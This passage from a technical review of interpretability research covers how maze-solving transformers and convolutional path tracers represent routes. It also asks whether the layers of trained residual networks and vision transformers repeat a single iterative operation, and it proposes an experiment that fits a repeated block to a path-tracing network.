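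The researchers also found an attention head in a smaller network that mainly attends to cells one path step from the current position. This head could help the network follow a corridor, but they did not test whether the network depends on it.

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* provides causal evidence for the map. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the map's features for single connections. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a network's activations as a few active features from a large set. In both six-layer networks they studied, attention in the first layer creates the connection features by copying the two cells of each connection to the semicolon that follows it.

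Switching on a feature for a connection that the maze didn't have could make a network plan a route through that connection. In one network, this worked 35% of the time. Switching a feature off was less effective. These results show that the networks use the stored connections to choose a route, but not how the later layers do this.

These transformers also write out the route one cell at a time and run all their layers again for each cell, so they don't need to mark the whole route in a single pass. In a corridor without side branches, the next cell is the neighbour that the route hasn't visited yet, so only a fork requires looking ahead. The best network in the probing study chose the right first cell in 86.7% of mazes of one type, compared with 98.0% for a randomly chosen later cell, which suggests the lookahead is the difficult part. A search for label spreading or path merging in these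 networks should therefore concentrate on forks.

### What may not carry over to convolutional networks

Path merging only partly matches layer-by-layer label spreading. As in label spreading, nearer vertices join a set at earlier layers, and later merges depend on earlier ones. But many sets grow at once, and a single merge can add a long stretch of path. Saparov and colleagues also didn't establish that every layer performs the same operation. They accepted both merges that match vertex numbers and merges that match positions in the input, so different layers could use different kinds.

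The speed of merging depends on attention, which lets a vertex copy from another vertex wherever it appears in the list. At layer 4 in the nine-vertex chain, vertex 1 copies from vertex 5 because vertex 5 is at the edge of vertex 1's set. If vertex 1 could copy only from vertex 2, as in a 3×3 convolution, its reach would grow by one step per layer, and merging would amount to spreading a separate label from every point at once.

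Graph neural networks have the same restriction because they pass messages only along links. Ye and colleagues note that L layers of message passing reach L steps, compared with 3^L for attention. Larger or dilated filters let a convolutional network jump further, but always by the same offsets in the image. In a folded corridor, a pixel at one of those offsets may belong to a different part of the corridor or be on the other side of a wall. Attention can connect each token to a different partner, depending on the information the token already contains.

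Merging paths also takes more memory than spreading a label, because each location must store a set of locations instead of one number. A 13×13 maze has 169 cells, more than the 128 channels in Schwarzschild and colleagues' maze solvers, so those networks couldn't give each cell its own channel. They might still use a more compact code or store sets only for junctions. But spreading a label from the start cell is simpler for a convolutional network that keeps the full resolution.

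Vision transformers have attention between distant patches, so they could merge paths in an image. A probe that looks for a mark at each location might then miss the path entirely. In the chain, vertex 1 holds the information that vertex 9 is reachable, and this information need not appear at vertex 9. Saparov and colleagues note that a network could also store the sets in reverse, with each vertex holding the vertices that can reach it. A researcher would need to examine both ends of a path, for example with a probe that compares two patches.

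## Whether the layers of a trained network repeat one operation

A network that spreads a label along a path is an unrolled recurrence only if its layers repeat one operation. Researchers have looked for this repetition in networks trained on photographs, but they seem to have published no such study of a network trained on path tracing. The results for photographs seem to conflict. Residual convolutional networks fail a test for iterative computation, but a vision transformer can keep most of its accuracy when two repeated blocks replace all 12 of its layers.

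### Building features and refining them

In *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2017), Greff and colleagues proposed that successive layers refine their estimates of the same features instead of computing new ones. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave this idea a precise form. If a residual block makes a small change F(h) to the activations h, the training loss L changes by roughly

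F(h) · ∂L/∂h.

The second factor is the gradient, which points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Training therefore favours blocks that move the activations against the gradient, each lowering the loss a little.

Jastrzębski and colleagues checked this in four kinds of residual network trained on small photographs. One had ten residual blocks and kept full resolution throughout, like the maze solvers. Its first few blocks changed the activations a lot, and deleting one of them could ruin the network's accuracy. The later blocks made much smaller changes that pointed more clearly against the gradient, and deleting a single one usually did little harm. The researchers concluded that early blocks mostly build representations and later ones mostly refine them.

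A path-tracing network might likewise use its early blocks to find walls or dashes and its later ones to move a label, so it makes sense to look for repetition only in the later blocks. But blocks can all move against the gradient without repeating one operation. A block that fills dead ends and a block that spreads a label do different things, yet both would lower the loss.

A more direct test is to repeat a block. Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the last block of a 110-layer network 20 extra times. The activations exploded until they scaled down the block's output. Accuracy on images near the decision boundary then rose from 43% to 53%, but the test set had only about 51 such images, so the gain is about five images.

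They also trained 110-layer networks that shared weights among the later blocks of each stage, a stage being a run of blocks at one resolution. These did worse than an ordinary 38-layer network with about as many parameters. Giving each step its own normalisation settings, which rescale the activations, largely fixed this. The error fell to 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for the 38-layer network and 6.13% for a 110-layer network with separate weights. Shared blocks could therefore largely replace separate ones, but they needed a few numbers specific to each step.

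### Three indices of iterative convergence

In *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?*, Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024) define an iterative method as one that repeats one operation and converges, meaning that further repetition keeps the answer close to the solution. They measure these two properties by disturbing a trained network and recording its classification error.

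| Index | Disturbance | Meaning of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Skip the rest of a stage after each block in turn | 1 if the first block already gives the final error, 0 if every early answer is at chance |
| Recurrence | Delete one block | 1 if deleting an earlier block does as much harm as deleting the last |
| Divergence | Apply the last block of a stage up to 16 more times | 0 if the extra applications do no harm |

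Suppose a ten-block network spreads a label one step per block and is tested on equal numbers of paths of each length from 1 to 10 steps. Deleting any one block makes it fail only on the 10-step paths, so its Recurrence Index is 1. Repeating the last block changes nothing, so its Divergence Index is 0. But its Convergence Index is only about 0.55, because after block 3, for example, it has finished only the paths of up to three steps. So an intermediate Convergence Index is no evidence against label spreading.

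Lippl and colleagues first showed that a residual network can carry out an iterative method. One of their examples is to recover a number z from x = 1.5z. The method starts with the estimate ẑ = x and repeatedly replaces it with

ẑ − 0.3(1.5ẑ − x).

If z is 1, the estimates are 1.5, 1.275, 1.151 and so on, getting closer to 1. A small residual network with suitable weights computes exactly these estimates.

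Trained networks instead approached the answer at a roughly constant speed and, when the researchers kept applying the last block, went past it at the same speed. It is as if a network moved from 1.5 to the answer, 1, in five steps of 0.1, and a sixth step took it to 0.9. This happened with both shared and separate weights.

The same pattern appeared in six 101-layer residual networks trained on photographs. Their error fell smoothly from block to block, but the networks did not perform well when the last block of any stage ran extra times. Lippl and colleagues conclude that residual networks can express iterative solutions but do not learn them under conventional training.

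The networks' Recurrence Index was close to 1, but this is weak evidence that their layers repeat an operation. Deleting any block except the first made almost no difference, and blocks that perform quite different operations would also score close to 1 if the network could do without any one of them. The index would be more informative on path tracing if the network had no spare layers, because each deletion should then reduce how far along a path it can trace.

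### Coupling the gradients

Lippl and colleagues also varied how similar the blocks' weights became. Ordinary training changes the weights of block t by an amount Δ_t that depends on that block alone. Full weight sharing changes every block by the average, Δ. Their method, soft gradient coupling, uses a mixture:

(1 − λ)Δ_t + λΔ.

All the blocks in a stage start with the same weights. If the changes to a particular weight in three blocks would be 3, 0 and 0, their average is 1. With λ = 0.5, the changes become 2, 0.5 and 0.5. With λ = 1, they all become 1, so the blocks stay identical and the stage is recurrent.

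Stronger coupling generally made the networks converge faster and diverge less, though the trend did not hold all the way to full sharing. Stronger coupling also consistently raised the error on both photographs and images of overlapping digits. A separate constraint that forced the networks to converge raised the error in nearly every case too.

These tasks may not need iteration. Lippl and colleagues suggest that Pathfinder and cABC might. Gradient coupling would suit these two tasks well because it leaves the network free to learn separate operations. If weak coupling helped networks trace long contours, that would suggest a repeated operation is useful but hard to find by ordinary training.

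### Phases in a vision transformer

*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a much more favourable conclusion about repetition. Its block-recurrent hypothesis is that a few blocks, each applied several times in a row, can reproduce a trained vision transformer's activations at every layer to within an average error ε. With two blocks, for example, applying the first seven times and then the second three times might reproduce the activations at layer 10. The hypothesis doesn't fix ε, so it can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

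To decide which layers each block should cover, the researchers compare every pair of layers by computing the cosine similarity of their activations for the same image patch. The resulting matrix tends to show runs of similar neighbouring layers, which the researchers call phases.

An algorithm then cuts the layers into a chosen number of phases. It scores each phase by the average similarity over all pairs of its layers, including each layer with itself, and picks the cuts with the highest total. Suppose a network has four layers, with a similarity of 0.9 between layers 1 and 2 and between layers 3 and 4, and 0.3 between all other pairs. A cut after layer 2 gives two phases that each score 0.95, for a total of 1.90. A cut after layer 1 or layer 3 gives a total of 1.67, so the algorithm cuts after layer 2.

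The algorithm returns as many phases as the researcher asks for, even if similarity declines steadily with the distance between layers. Similar activations also don't imply similar operations, as Jacobs and colleagues point out. In a residual network, neighbouring layers have similar activations whenever each layer makes a small change, whatever that change is.

### Training Raptor

Jacobs and colleagues therefore built a surrogate, a second network that imitates the first, and called it Raptor. It has one block per phase and applies each block as many times as the phase has layers. Training has two stages:

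1. Each block learns its own phase separately. At first, part of the training gives it the original network's activations at one layer and asks for those at the next. The other part makes it continue from its own outputs, and this gradually takes over.
2. The researchers join the blocks and train the whole surrogate on its own outputs, with the original's activations at all 12 layers as targets.

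The block must be trained on its own outputs because small errors accumulate. A three-block Raptor trained only to predict each layer's output from the correct output of the layer before scored 3.9% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Adding training on its own outputs raised the score to 72.7%.

The full method gave the results below for DINOv2. The accuracy figures come from linear classifiers trained on the final activations. The segmentation score measures how well a similar classifier labels each part of a scene.

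| Network | Layers covered by each block | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, two blocks | 1–7, 8–12 | 81.2 | 39.6 |
| Raptor, three blocks | 1–7, 8–10, 11–12 | 83.0 | 43.0 |
| Raptor, four blocks | 1–4, 5–7, 8–10, 11–12 | 83.2 | 43.6 |
| Original | 12 separate layers | 84.5 | 47.5 |

Two blocks recover 96% of the original's ImageNet accuracy, and three recover 98%. Two blocks recover only 83% on segmentation, which is closer to marking a path because it needs the right answer at each location instead of one answer for the whole image.

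Jacobs and colleagues also tested the original network by replacing one, two or three of its layers with other layers from the same network. Accuracy held up when the replacements came from the same phase and collapsed when they came from a different one. This is better evidence about the original network than the surrogate's behavior. But residual networks often still work after losing a layer, so a replacement may work merely because it does little harm. Deleting the layer instead of replacing it would be a useful control.

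Two other details weaken the case for a learned, repeated operation. First, Raptor reproduced the activations of untrained transformers better than those of trained ones. The layers of an untrained transformer have independent random weights, so they share no learned operation. Second, each Raptor block uses its step number to rescale its outputs, which lets it behave somewhat differently at each step. Adding this rescaling raised accuracy by 2.5 points.

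### One block for every layer

Two studies from 2026 repeat a single block through the whole network. In *One Block, Multiple Depths*, Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026) object that Raptor still has several distinct blocks, needs the original network's intermediate activations for training, and performs worse than the network it imitates. They trained a single repeated block to match only DINOv2's final activations, and it scored 79.4% on ImageNet.

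Most of the remaining gap closed when they let part of the block change with depth. Their design stores several sets of weights for the part of the block that processes each patch separately, and blends them in proportions that depend on the step. With eight sets, accuracy rose to 83.9%. They also trained networks of three sizes directly on ImageNet, with these accuracies:

| Size | Separate layers (%) | One repeated block (%) | One block with four blended sets (%) |
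|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 79.9 | 70.6 | 78.2 |
| Base | 82.8 | 76.4 | 83.0 |
| Large | 84.1 | 78.3 | 83.8 |

Strict repetition therefore lowers scores by about 6 to 9 points here, and letting the weights vary with depth recovers most of the loss. In the networks trained to imitate DINOv2, each set of weights came to dominate a run of neighbouring steps. These runs resemble Raptor's phases, although the training did not specify them.

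Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, found that repeating one block lowered the score much less in wide networks. They trained their networks from scratch, not to imitate an existing network as Raptor does. At the base size, one repeated block scored 77.9% and separate layers scored 78.9%. At the small size, the scores were 68.1% and 78.2%. The repeated base-size block did about as well as the one Bulat and colleagues trained, but the network with separate layers scored almost 4 points lower than its counterpart in their study. The apparent drop from repetition therefore depends a good deal on how well researchers train the network with separate layers.

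Byra and colleagues also found that one block, reused with the same weights, can do different jobs at different steps. Its attention picked out the main object best around the middle of the run, while classification kept improving until the end. They also removed 60% of the components of one of its weight matrices. Accuracy was about 54% when they chose a separate set to remove at each step, and about 23% when they removed the same set throughout.

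### Two meanings of "iterative"

The findings of Lippl and colleagues and those of Jacobs and colleagues mostly don't contradict each other, because the two groups studied different architectures and asked different questions. Lippl and colleagues studied convolutional networks, and they count a network as iterative only if its answer still holds after extra steps. Jacobs and colleagues studied transformers, and they ask whether a few blocks can reproduce the activations over the network's existing layers. They do find that the direction of the activations settles in the last layers, but this doesn't show what further layers would do.

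A network can meet one standard and fail the other. The network that moves from 1.5 to 1 in five equal steps subtracts 0.1 each time, so one repeated block can reproduce it exactly. That network still fails the divergence test at the sixth step.

Gruszczynski, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Training Crossroads for Recurrent Vision Transformers*, trained a single-block transformer to classify photographs into 100 categories by running the block for 12 steps. It scored 65.8% at 12 steps but only 2.9% at 60, close to the 1% expected by chance. The network applies the same block at every step, so a failure to converge can't show that a network's layers do different things.

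### From the surrogate back to the original

A good surrogate shows that repeating one block can reproduce what the original computes, but not that the original's layers all perform the same step. A repeated block could contain several operations and switch between them. It might not need a step number to do this, because the activations change from layer to layer and may indicate which operation comes next.

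Training on intermediate activations makes this kind of imitation harder but doesn't rule it out. Training only on the final activations leaves much more room for it. Bulat and colleagues' single-block imitation of DINOv2 evidently reached a similar result to the original in a different way. Its final accuracy was within about 5 points of the original's, but when they matched each of its steps to the most similar layer of the original, even the last steps matched no layer beyond the seventh.

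One way to get closer to the original would be to fit the block to half of the later layers and test it on the other half. If the later layers all perform one step, the block should also predict what the unseen layers do. A block that had learned a list of separate operations would not be expected to predict them. A failed prediction would be harder to interpret, because layers can perform the same step in different channels.

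### Fitting a repeated block to a path tracer

A hypothetical convolutional network has ten residual blocks at full resolution and is trained to mark everything connected to a starting point. Its first two blocks find the walls, and each of the other eight seems to advance the mark by two cells, so it can trace paths of up to 16 steps. Networks of this general kind solve mazes about equally well whether or not their blocks share weights, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the eight blocks repeat one operation.

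The researcher would keep the first two blocks and the output layers, and fit a single block to the other eight. The new block should be no larger than one of the originals and receive no step number. As with Raptor, it would first learn from the correct activations and then from its own, using only paths of up to 16 steps.

The comparison between the surrogate and the original network should give extra weight to the mark, because a surrogate could miss a mark that occupies one of 128 channels and still reproduce more than 99% of the activations. A linear probe trained on the original can show whether the mark reaches each cell after the same block in both networks. Fitting a block to an untrained network in the same way would show how much of the match comes from the architecture.

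The researcher would then run the fitted block for 20 passes on a path of 40 steps. If the block spreads the label, the label should advance two cells per pass and reach the end on the last pass. Folding the corridor would fit the longer path in an image of the same size, so unfamiliar image dimensions couldn't cause a failure.

This would be a hard test, because neither the original nor the training examples contain a solution for such a path. If the surrogate traced it correctly, the operation it extracted from the eight blocks would have to be fairly general. But the surrogate might have averaged the original's eight slightly different versions of the step into one that works better than any of them.

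The surrogate could fail because it loses the wall information, even if the layers do repeat one operation. The original network receives the maze only once, so every pass has to preserve the walls as well as move the mark. If each pass kept 99% of the wall signal, about 92% would remain after eight passes and 82% after 20, and the mark might start to leak through the walls. Restoring the wall information at every pass would show whether this was the cause.

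The block might also become unstable, like the single-block transformer that collapsed at 60 steps. Gruszczynski and colleagues made such networks much more robust by training them to give the right answer at several points along a longer run. One version trained for 96 steps scored 63.5% at 96 steps and 61.3% at 192. A path-tracing surrogate could similarly learn to leave short paths unchanged once they are finished. But the researcher should not train it on longer paths, because it could then learn to spread a label whether or not the original network does.

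The researcher could run an even more direct test, without a surrogate, by inserting extra copies of one of the later original blocks into the network. If that block reads and writes the mark in the same format, each copy should extend the network's reach by two cells, and 12 copies should take it from 16 steps to 40.
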